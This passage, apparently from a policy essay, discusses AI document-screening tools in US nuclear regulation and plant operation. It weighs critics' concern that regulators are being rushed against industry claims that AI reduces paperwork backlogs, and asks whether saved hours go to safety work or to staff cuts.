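The Trump administration wants the NRC to approve new reactors within 18 months and aims to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The NRC's chairman says the agency is becoming a regulator that enables and accelerates the use of nuclear technology (Rorie, 2026, *NRC balancing safety and speed, Nieh says*).

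Critics think governments are putting speed ahead of safety. Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025) argues that governments are weakening radiation standards without well-tested replacements and making nuclear regulators less independent, and that officials justify this by citing a supposed AI arms race. The argument is more about the rules than about how an assistant affects an engineer, but it matters here because an agency under pressure to approve reactors quickly has more reason to count the months AI saves than to look for questions the review missed.

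AI companies also have a stake in the outcome, since their data centres need electricity. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has invested in Atomic Canyon. These interests are a good reason for someone outside these companies to test NIVA, though they do not show that it is unsafe.

The industry replies that it needs the help. Jerrold Vincent, Nuclearn's co-founder, told IEEE Spectrum that plants are struggling with ageing equipment and an ageing workforce, and that AI is good at the paperwork of running a reactor. Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear* says that staff spend a growing part of the day on documents instead of engineering. Nuclearn adds that a backlog of work is itself a safety risk. Davis-Besse supports that point, because problem reports there came in faster than inspectors could keep up with them.

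The reply is convincing if the saved time goes back into safety work. EPRI's 2022 report says that some plants will choose to spend it discussing their most serious problems. But Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE*, which describes another screening tool, presents the benefit as savings equivalent to cutting several full-time staff. A plant that automated half its screening could well become safer if it kept its engineers, but if it cut their jobs, fewer people would be there to notice the software's mistakes. Nuclearn's customers could provide useful evidence by publishing how they used the hours they saved.
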